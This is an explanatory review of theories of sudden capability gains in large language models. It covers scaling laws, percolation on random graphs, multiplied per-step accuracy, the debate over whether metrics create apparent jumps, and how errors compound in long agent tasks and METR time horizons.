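# Models of emergent abilities based on combining skills, random graphs and percolation

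## Sudden gains with scale and the idea that abilities are built from parts

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Developers improve these models mainly by scaling them up, which means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computation. On average, performance improves smoothly with scale. On some tasks, though, models fail almost completely until they reach a certain size, and then succeed. Several theories explain this pattern by assuming that a complex ability is made up of simpler ones, which the model needs all at once. They use elementary probability and the mathematics of random networks, and their predictions differ considerably.

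Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. This definition has the advantage of covering both gradual and sudden improvement. Their commentary goes further and describes performance that stays near random up to a critical scale and then rises well above random, an increase that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes emergence as sudden, but notes that other researchers attribute the suddenness to the choice of scoring metric. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, prefer the term "slow emergence" because most tasks improve gradually and often look abrupt only on a logarithmic axis.

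Three-digit addition is the standard example of a sudden gain with scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that in GPT-3, the series of models that OpenAI released in 2020, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters gets less than 1% of such sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model gets 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model gets 80%. Such jumps are the exception, but Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reported that performance rose smoothly with size on most of the 204 tasks in BIG-Bench, a benchmark that 450 researchers put together.

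Abrupt gains make forecasting hard. A developer who finds no trace of an ability in a small model learns little about whether the next model will have it, and Ganguli and colleagues point out that this may be true of harmful abilities as well as arithmetic. A theory that predicted the scale at which an ability jumps would let developers prepare tests and safeguards before training the model.

### Loss, excess loss and scaling laws

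Training aims to lower a single number, the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. The average loss over a large body of text measures how well the model predicts language in general.

Even a perfect predictor of text would have a positive loss, because writers can choose what to write next. The uncertainty from those choices is the entropy of text, and a model's excess loss is its loss above that entropy. Arora and Goyal illustrate the difference with an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader has no doubt who "they" are, so a question about it has zero entropy. A model that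 assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on that question, and all of it is excess loss.

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how loss falls as parameters and training data grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula that researchers now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that the team went on to build:

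L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of text. The excess loss is the sum of A/N^α, the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β, the penalty for training on only D tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the constants to four digits from the original paper's source files: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

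Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants above, the parameter term is 0.085 and the data term is 0.142, so the excess loss is 0.227 and the total loss is 1.92. If both N and D grow tenfold, the excess halves to 0.113, while the total falls only 6%, to 1.81. The tenfold increase divides the data term by 10^0.28, about 1.9, and the parameter term by 10^0.34, about 2.2. Arora and Goyal argue that the excess loss reflects a model's mistakes on actual tasks, so scaling up can remove a large part of those mistakes even when the total loss barely falls.

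The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit, to 240 data points reconstructed from a published figure, gives E = 1.8172 and exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658. With these constants, a tenfold scale-up divides the excess by nearly 2.3, so "roughly halves" is if anything cautious. The bigger problem is E, which is the level at which the fitted curve would flatten out at infinite scale. Nobody has measured the entropy of text at this precision, and the two fits disagree about E by 0.12, more than half of the excess loss that the original constants give for Chinchilla. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, concluded that the practical recipe of about twenty tokens per parameter is robust, but in the same tests, adding various constants to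 the parameter counts moved the fitted E anywhere between 1.565 and 1.897. This would be a serious problem for a theory that needed the value of the excess loss, but Arora and Goyal use only the shape of the law. They print E as 1.61, which is probably a slip and doesn't affect their argument.

Loss is also easier to predict than performance on any single task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than a given day. Loss is averaged over all text, and sums are a tiny part of it. The halving also requires data and parameters to grow together. The GPT-3 models all trained on the same amount of text, so only the parameter term shrank between 13 and 175 billion parameters, yet accuracy on addition still rose from 8% to 80%.

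### A complex ability as several simpler ones

To explain how a moderate fall in errors can produce a leap on one task, the theories also assume that abilities are built from skills. In this literature, a skill is a basic competence that understanding a text or doing a task may require, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or carrying a digit. The theories assume that skills exist but don't list them. A skill combination, or k-tuple, is a set of k skills that a single text or task requires.

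There are about 400 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000, but Chinchilla's whole training run had only 1.4 trillion tokens. A model that can handle a fair share of these sets must therefore be combining skills it learned separately. Arora and Goyal built their theory around this point. Their main theorem, which rests on several assumptions, is that competence on combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence on single skills.

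Researchers have found the parts of one simple ability inside a network. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, an openly available series of language models, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeating sequence. The model does this with two kinds of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens feed into a prediction. One kind attends to the previous token and the other copies. During training, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns from just after the jump on the copy from just before it, that copy gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the ability has at least two necessary parts. But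 the models are tiny by current standards and the task is close to a toy, so the result is only weak evidence about whether arithmetic or reasoning works the same way.

If abilities are built from parts, the simplest way to get a sudden jump is by multiplying probabilities. Suppose that a task has k steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that one wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of a right answer is then p^k. With ten steps, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts when p is 0.5, 11% of the time when p is 0.8, and 60% of the time when p is 0.95. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, illustrates this with coins. As each coin becomes more likely to land heads, the chance that all k of them do stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.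 The curve is smooth, with no special value of p, and the "jump" is its steep part.

Other theories explain the jump by how the parts are connected. They treat the parts as nodes in a network and training as a process that adds links between them. The ability depends on whether one part can be reached from another. Such networks can have a genuine threshold.

### Random graphs and the giant component

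A random graph links each pair of its n nodes with the same small probability, independently of every other pair. Let d be the average number of links per node. When d is small, the nodes form many small clusters, but as d grows, most of them come to belong to one big cluster. That cluster is called a giant component if it holds a fixed share g of all nodes however large n is.

The review *The structure and function of complex networks* gives a short argument for the size of g. A node lies outside the giant component exactly when all its neighbours do. If a share u of the nodes lies outside, a node with j neighbours is outside with probability u^j. The number of neighbours follows a Poisson distribution with mean d, and the average of u^j over that distribution is exp(−d(1 − u)). Since g = 1 − u, the result is

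g = 1 − exp(−d g)

The equation g = 1 − exp(−d g) always has the solution g = 0. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) uses a drawing to show when there is another. It plots the straight line y = g and the curve y = 1 − exp(−d g), which both start at the origin. The line has slope 1 there, while the curve has slope d and then bends over. If d is 1 or less, the curve never gets above the line, so the two meet only at zero. If d is greater than 1, the curve starts out above the line and crosses it further along, where g is the size of the giant component.

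| Average links per node (d) | Share of nodes in the giant component (g) | Chance that two random nodes are both in it (g²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The percolation threshold is the density of links at which a giant component first appears. The name comes from percolation theory, which began as the study of liquids seeping through porous material and now covers such thresholds on many kinds of network. For the random graph, the threshold is d = 1.

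The giant component's share of the network grows continuously from zero. Just past the threshold it is about 2(d − 1), so the curve has a kink at d = 1 but no vertical step. In a finite network the kink is rounded. Exactly at the threshold, the largest cluster has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, which is around 1% of a network of a million nodes.

The threshold of one link per node also depends on the links falling evenly. If some nodes have many more links than others, the condition for a giant component is that the average of j(j − 2) over all nodes is greater than zero, where j is a node's number of links. For example, if a tenth of the nodes have five links each and the rest have none, the average is only half a link per node, yet a giant component exists and contains that tenth. Skills surely differ a great deal in how many texts call on them, so a theory that uses the threshold of 1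 needs a justification for assuming evenness. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes the random graph as "a good straw man" that few people take seriously as a model of real systems.

### Where the jump lies, how it shifts and how steep it is

A theory of emergent abilities can predict the scale at which an ability jumps, how that scale shifts when the task changes, and how steep the jump is. Evidence for one of these predictions is often no evidence for the others.

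A claim about where a sudden change occurs has to name a control variable, meaning the quantity that is increased, and the value at which the change happens. For the random graph, "one link per node" does this exactly, but nobody knows what to count as a node or a link in a language model. Parameters are easy to count, but the number at which an ability appears differs between model families. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues list 14 other tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not. They also report that GPT-3 failed at every size on a test of word meanings in context. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, but PaLM, which has the same broad type of architecture, later passed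 at 540 billion parameters. Results can also differ between models of the same size. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten copies of each Pythia model that differed in their random starting values, and in the smaller sizes some copies learned to continue a repeated sequence while others never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. A threshold given in parameters is therefore at best a statement about averages within one family of models.

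Windows on Theory compares sudden gains with scale to the progress of an athlete in training, whose jump height rises smoothly while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. The height of the hurdle is known, but the equivalent threshold for a language task usually is not, because nobody can break the task into its parts before solving it.

A theory could predict how far the threshold shifts between two tasks without predicting either threshold. In GPT-3, for example, three-digit addition emerged at 13 billion parameters and four- or five-digit addition at 175 billion, and the theory would need to predict only the size of that gap. If the success rates of individual steps multiply, a model that succeeds half the time can have an error rate of 6.7% per step on a ten-step task and 3.4% on a twenty-step task, so doubling the steps roughly halves the permissible error. In the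 random graph, the threshold stays at one link per node whatever the size, so a network with twice as many nodes needs twice as many links in total. Shifts look like the most promising thing to test, since some of the unknown constants cancel when one compares two tasks on the same models.

The steepness of a transition can be measured by how far the control variable must move to take the outcome from 10% to 90%. The giant component grows from 10% to 90% of the nodes as the number of links per node rises from 1.05 to 2.56, a factor of about 2.4. For success on a ten-step task to rise from 10% to 90%, the per-step error has to fall from 21% to 1%, a factor of about 20. If per-step error fell only as fast as excess loss, halving with each tenfold scale-up, that would take more than four factors of ten in both data and parameters. GPT-3 went from 8% to 80% on addition within a thirteenfold increase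 in parameters alone, so if the jump comes from multiplying the success rates of the steps, per-step error must have fallen much faster than the average loss. The GPT-3 results can't distinguish this explanation from percolation, because there is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and a whole percolation transition would fit in that gap.

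## Multiplying per-step accuracy

The simplest of these theories multiplies the success rates of the steps. If a task has n steps and p is the per-step accuracy, meaning the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier ones were right, then

success = p^n

The formula assumes that getting the earlier steps right makes the next step no easier or harder, which may not be true of real models. What happens after a mistake doesn't affect the formula, because one mistake already makes the answer wrong.

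On a 20-step task, a model with per-step accuracy p = 0.90 succeeds 12% of the time, compared with 36% at p = 0.95 and 82% at p = 0.99. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 is an increase of only a tenth, but success rises almost sevenfold. The per-step error, 1 − p, explains this better, because it falls from 10% to 1%. A model with a 10% error rate averages two mistakes in 20 steps, so it rarely finishes the task without one.

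A model with per-step accuracy p completes an n-step task half the time when p^n = 1/2, or p = 2^(−1/n). For large n, the error rate per step is then about 0.69/n.

| Steps (n) | p for 10% success | p for 50% success | p for 90% success | Cut in per-step error between 10% and 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 9-fold |
| 5 | 0.631 | 0.871 | 0.979 | 18-fold |
| 20 | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.995 | 21-fold |
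| 100 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 22-fold |

### How steep the rise is

Accuracy on long tasks rises very sharply with p. With 100 steps, it goes from 10% to 90% as p increases from 0.977 to 0.999. But developers control scale, not p, so the steepness that matters to them depends on how fast scale reduces the per-step error. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not measured.

When the per-step error is small, the success rate p^n is close to exp(−n × error). Success is 10% when n × error is 2.30 and 90% when it is 0.105, so going from 10% to 90% requires a 22-fold cut in error, whatever the value of n. Suppose that error falls in proportion to 1/S^a, where S is the scale and a is positive. The scale must then grow by 1.34/a orders of magnitude. If a is 1, this is a 22-fold increase. If a is 0.3, which is about the rate at which excess loss falls, it is four and a half orders of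 magnitude.

Longer tasks move the rise in accuracy to larger models but do not make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. The scale at which the model succeeds half the time grows as n^(1/a), so doubling the number of steps n doubles that scale if a is 1 and multiplies it by about ten if a is 0.3.

For short tasks, the cut in error is smaller than 22-fold, as the table shows. The result is exact at every length if the power law applies to the loss per token, −log p, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). The probability of success is then exp(−n × (N/c)^(−a)), where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant, so the curves for one token and a hundred tokens have the same shape.

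Schaeffer and colleagues nevertheless describe the curve as sharp for longer sequences, and it does look sharp in their plots. I think this is because of the range of model sizes they plot. The smallest model shown often partly solves a short task, but on a long task the small models score near zero, so the plot includes the flat part of the curve.

The success rate also rises from near zero faster than it approaches 100%. Going from 0.1% to 10% success takes a threefold cut in loss per token, while going from 90% to 99% takes a tenfold cut. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so the rise seems sudden.

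GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition at 13 and 175 billion parameters give a rough value for the exponent a. As success rises from 8% to 80%, n × error falls from 2.53 to 0.22, an elevenfold cut over a 13.5-fold increase in parameters. That makes a about 0.93, whatever the number of steps in a sum. The same curve gives 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, which agrees with the scores below 1% that Ganguli and colleagues report for smaller models. The check is weak, since two constants will always fit two points and many other curves would also be near zero there. The exponent is more informative, because it is almost three times the 0.34 in the parameter term of the Chinchilla law. The formula has a control variable, p, with a threshold value, but it doesn't explain why p should improve that fast or show at what scale a model reaches the threshold.

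### All-or-nothing scoring

The n steps can be understood as the tokens of an answer, in which case the jump comes from a scoring rule that gives credit only if every token is right. They can also be understood as parts that the task itself requires, so an answer missing one part fails under any sensible score.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a model's error per token falls smoothly with scale, and that the jump comes from researchers choosing a metric that distorts this error. They add that small test sets make weak models look completely incapable, and that there are too few large models to fill in the upper part of the curve. Their alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. For an answer of n tokens, its expected value is roughly n × the error per token, so it falls in proportion to the error and has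 no flat stretch.

They tested this on the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models were asked to multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they counted only exact answers, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n implies.

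The geometric fall is the most direct support for the paper's formula, and the extra questions do show that small models score above zero. Smoothness is harder to support with four models. The two largest differ 26-fold in size, and if a is close to 1, the entire rise from 10% to 90% fits between them. A sudden change in edit distance could fit there too.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They scored emergence by dividing the gap between the best and worst performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence by this score. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under either exact string match, to which p^n applies, or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on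 the correct option and 0 otherwise.

Multiple-choice grade scores a single decision, so p^n can't explain a jump in it. The jump would come from the cut-off, since on a question with two options the grade goes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right option moves from 0.49 to 0.51. Schaeffer et al. tested this by rescoring tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade. They used the Brier score, which for two options is the squared distance between 1 and the probability on the right option, and the jumps disappeared. This is better evidence that the metric causes the jumps than their finding that more than 92% of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appear under multiple-choice grade or exact string match. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

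They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. As networks that compress and reconstruct small photographs grew, their average reconstruction error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters, but seemed to jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting several right in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they aren't evidence that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

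There is a statistical worry as well. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with around 40 metrics and 10 model families, and among so many combinations some will look like jumps by chance. (The product is about 88,000; the paper gives a million.)

Schaeffer has stated the result more strongly than the paper does, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's limitations section says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that nothing in the paper rules out real ones.

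### Tasks that need every part

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, attribute the jump in performance to the task. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise from random pixels in stages. Each image showed one object that was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The eight combinations of these attributes are the nodes of what they call a concept graph, in which a link joins two combinations that differ in one attribute. The concept distance between two combinations is the number of attributes on which they differ.

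The training set had 5,000 images from four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one attribute. Of the other four, three are one step away from the training set, and the small blue triangle is two steps away. After each epoch (a pass through the training images), the researchers used the model to generate 50 images of each combination. Three simple classifiers then identified each image's shape, colour and size.

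New combinations appeared in order of distance. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch but strongly favoured red, the majority colour, until about the 10th. Around the 20th epoch it could draw blue objects in combinations one step away, and around the 40th it suddenly produced small blue triangles. The order stayed the same when the researchers added a fourth attribute, background colour.

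Okawa and colleagues scored images of the small blue triangle in two ways. An additive score, which gives credit for each attribute separately, rose smoothly, while a multiplicative score, which gives credit only when all three are right, jumped. The jump doesn't show that the product formula fits, because they defined accuracy as the product. A test of the formula would compare the share of images with all three attributes right to the product of the shares with each attribute right.

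The separate curves for each attribute are also evidence against a simple product. Colour was the bottleneck until late in training. Once shape and size are nearly perfect, the product is close to colour accuracy alone, so the jump in the combination is mostly a late jump in colour. The experiment does support the weaker claim that all the parts are necessary, since an image with the right shape and size but the wrong colour is not a small blue triangle.

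They add a toy model in which a task needs n separate abilities. At each time step, the network learns each missing ability with probability q, and it never forgets one. The chance that it has all of them after t steps is (1 − (1 − q)^t)^n. With q at 1%, this chance reaches one half after about 270 steps for 10 abilities, 500 for 100 and 720 for 1,000. The required time grows only with the logarithm of n.

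In this model, unlike the power law above, the share of abilities still missing falls exponentially with time, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 300 steps for any large n. With 10 abilities, the rise lasts from step 157 to step 454, nearly a threefold increase in training time. With 1,000 abilities, it lasts from step 605 to step 911, a 1.5-fold increase. So in this model, tasks with more parts have sharper jumps on a logarithmic axis. Whether they do in real models depends on how the error on each part falls, which multiplying accuracies doesn't determine.

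One failure that Okawa and colleagues report is a problem for both versions. They trained a model on another four combinations, in which every attribute still took both values but the only small objects were triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, and further training on one of the missing combinations didn't fix this. The product formula assumes that a model with all the parts can use them together. The training data here contained circles and small objects, yet the model never separated size from shape.

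The researchers also used 15,000 photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. New combinations appeared only partly in order of distance, since one appeared before the model had finished fitting its training images. The face classifiers had accuracies of only 96%, 86% and 95%. If their errors are independent, even a perfect image generator would score only about 78% on the product of the three attribute accuracies.

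### Partial credit and the structure of a task

Lubana, who worked on the image experiments, later challenged the use of token edit distance. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, take the sum 10 + 11 = 21 and two wrong answers, 22 and 11. Each has one wrong digit, so each is one edit from the truth. But 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. A metric that ignores the value of a digit's position treats them as equally good attempts at addition. (The averaged formula that they print gives both answers 0.5 rather than the 1 they state, which makes no difference to the argument.)

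The example also shows that partial credit does not always match the intuition behind it. Quanta Magazine observed that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34, and Koyejo described a metric that checks the digits one by one. That metric would score 376 and 978 equally, since each has one wrong digit, even though 376 is much closer to the correct answer, 378.

The objection undermines the inference that a model is gradually learning to add because its edit distance improves smoothly. The model may instead be learning how many digits an answer usually has, or how to guess the first one. The objection does not show that performance would jump under a better metric. Lubana and colleagues considered two hypothetical answers and didn't rescore GPT-3's outputs, and an error measured in numerical distance might also fall smoothly.

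In the same Quanta Magazine article, Wei replied that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. The Windows on Theory post agrees that many jumps vanish under another metric but argues that reasoning tasks are different, because a long chain of reasoning needs each step and one error can send the rest off track. The post adds that even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation can't.

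These positions are more compatible than the titles suggest. Testing whether a model can finish a long procedure requires an all-or-nothing score, but a score that changes before the model succeeds is more useful for forecasting the next model. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and very large test sets for anyone who prefers all-or-nothing metrics.

### Jumps under continuous metrics

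In the 2025 version of their paper, Lubana and colleagues list jumps that appear even with continuous metrics, which would not happen if scoring were the only source of jumps. Examples include a sudden improvement in mean squared error on a regression task and a sudden drop in loss while BERT, an early language model, was learning. They also dispute the assumption that the loss on each token follows a power law. They argue that the average over many tokens does, but that individual tokens behave very differently. A follow-up paper by Schaeffer himself found discontinuous progress on the tokens that matter for a task. This fits the high exponent in the GPT-3 arithmetic. If p itself can jump, p^n jumps too, and multiplication no longer explains the jump.

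A gradual process may still underlie an abrupt improvement. Windows on Theory describes a network learning parity, which means determining whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Its error and loss both drop abruptly, while the weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually. Nobody would find those weights without already knowing the solution, so this kind of gradual change is of little use for forecasting.

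Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how training runs differ by chance. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training from hundreds of random starting points at each network size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that hadn't. A developer who trains one model per size sees a jump in accuracy when an unsuccessful run at one size is followed by a successful run at the next, but the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually with size.

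Multiplying per-step accuracies could still produce two clusters in exact accuracy. Over 40 digits, per-step accuracies of 0.90 and 0.99 give success rates of 1.5% and 67%, so modest differences in per-step accuracy between runs would become large differences in exact accuracy. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and still found the clusters.

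They then repeated the exercise with the open Qwen2.5 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training large models from scratch many times would cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer 80 times, each time continuing training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs of the 500-million-parameter model formed two clusters, one with accuracy near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Guessing would score 25%. The loss on the answers also split, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at least 25% in every run.

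This is evidence that scoring is not a complete explanation, though it comes from small models that were partially reset rather than trained independently. It also gives little support to the product formula. The runs in the lower cluster had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, which is a single prerequisite, and explaining the split doesn't require many steps to succeed together.

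## Whether steps fail independently

The formula p^n predicts success on a task of n steps from the per-step accuracy p. It works only if mistakes at different steps are unrelated, the error rate stays constant throughout the task, nothing repairs a mistake, and joining steps is no harder than doing them separately. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions on language models. Most of the tests vary task length rather than model size, so they provide direct evidence about the formula but only indirect evidence about sudden gains with scale.

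### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task whose main difficulty is its length. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. Five got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling.

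To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's own answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did, and this held even for models with over 200 billion parameters. Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, this is good evidence that one mistake makes the next more likely. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Those models did not refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, which may explain why.

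The same pattern appears in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through actions such as editing files or running commands. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Some of this increase may come from hard tasks on which every step is error-prone, so it is weaker evidence that one error causes the next than the planted errors are.

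Steps therefore don't fail independently, but this affects p^n less than one might expect, because p is the chance of getting a step right when every earlier step was right. It does mean that average accuracy over all steps is a poor estimate of p. Suppose a step goes wrong 4.8% of the time after a correct step and 57% of the time, twelve times as often, after a wrong one. In the long run, one step in ten is wrong. Using p = 0.9 gives a 12% chance of finishing 20 steps without a mistake, but the true chance is 38%, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs.

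### Whether the error rate is constant

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether p changes along a run that has had no mistakes so far, by giving models an error-free record. Smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but accuracy at turn 100 improved with size and was nearly perfect for the models with over 200 billion parameters. So for large models on this simple task, the assumption of a constant rate is roughly right up to 100 turns.

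Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks and found that a p^n curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The only alternatives were a straight line and a sudden cliff, so the result doesn't show that the error rate is constant. Within long runs, the average accuracy of a step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. That average includes steps taken after a mistake, so the fall doesn't show whether the error rate is constant either.

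Mittal's results allow a more direct check, because under p^n, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In one task, the model follows a hidden chain of links by calling a lookup tool once per link. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of 8-link chains 87% of the time, so p^n predicts 76% for 16 links, but it scored 13%. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 both succeeded 67% of the time at 8 links and scored 0% and 27% at 16, where p^n predicts 45%. These results suggest that the error rate rises along the chain, though they are noisy. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per score, and two of the small models did better at 16 links than at 8.

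A model's error rate can also stay constant because of how its work is organised. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. A new call to the model handled each move and received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew, as one would expect when no call can see the history of the run. This suggests that the rising error rates elsewhere come from the accumulating record rather than the number of steps.

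Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the premise at the level of tokens. With a 1% error rate on every token, a 100-token answer would be entirely correct only 37% of the time, and the chance would shrink towards zero for longer texts. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors on the others become negligible as context builds up. If only 9 tokens in 100 could be wrong, the same 1% error rate would give 91%. This is a sensible correction to what counts as a step. Their stronger claim, that decay is not exponential, requires the number of error-prone tokens to grow more slowly than the text. A fixed share of 9% would still give exponential decay, but at a slower rate. They describe the slower growth as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has measured the terms of their formula together on one benchmark.

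### Half-lives and the METR ratio

The largest body of data on long tasks comes from the research organisation METR, which estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled human and then fits a curve of an AI agent's success rate against that time. The agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the curve passes through 80%.

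Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, so each agent has a half-life. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the model's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

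A constant failure rate also fixes the ratio of the two horizons. If success after t minutes is exp(−λt), the 50% horizon is ln 2/λ and the 80% horizon is ln 1.25/λ, so the ratio is

ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1

for every agent, whatever its failure rate λ. Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, and considered the difference to be within the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are generally 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. And on METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

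| | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 3.5 |
| o3 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.7 |

The ratios for GPT-5 and o3 are calculated from the slopes of curves that Ruiqi Zhao fitted to METR's data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). On METR's newer suite of 228 tasks, nine of the ten strongest models in Zhao's analysis have slopes that imply a ratio of 4 or more. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the ratio only measures how steep that curve is.

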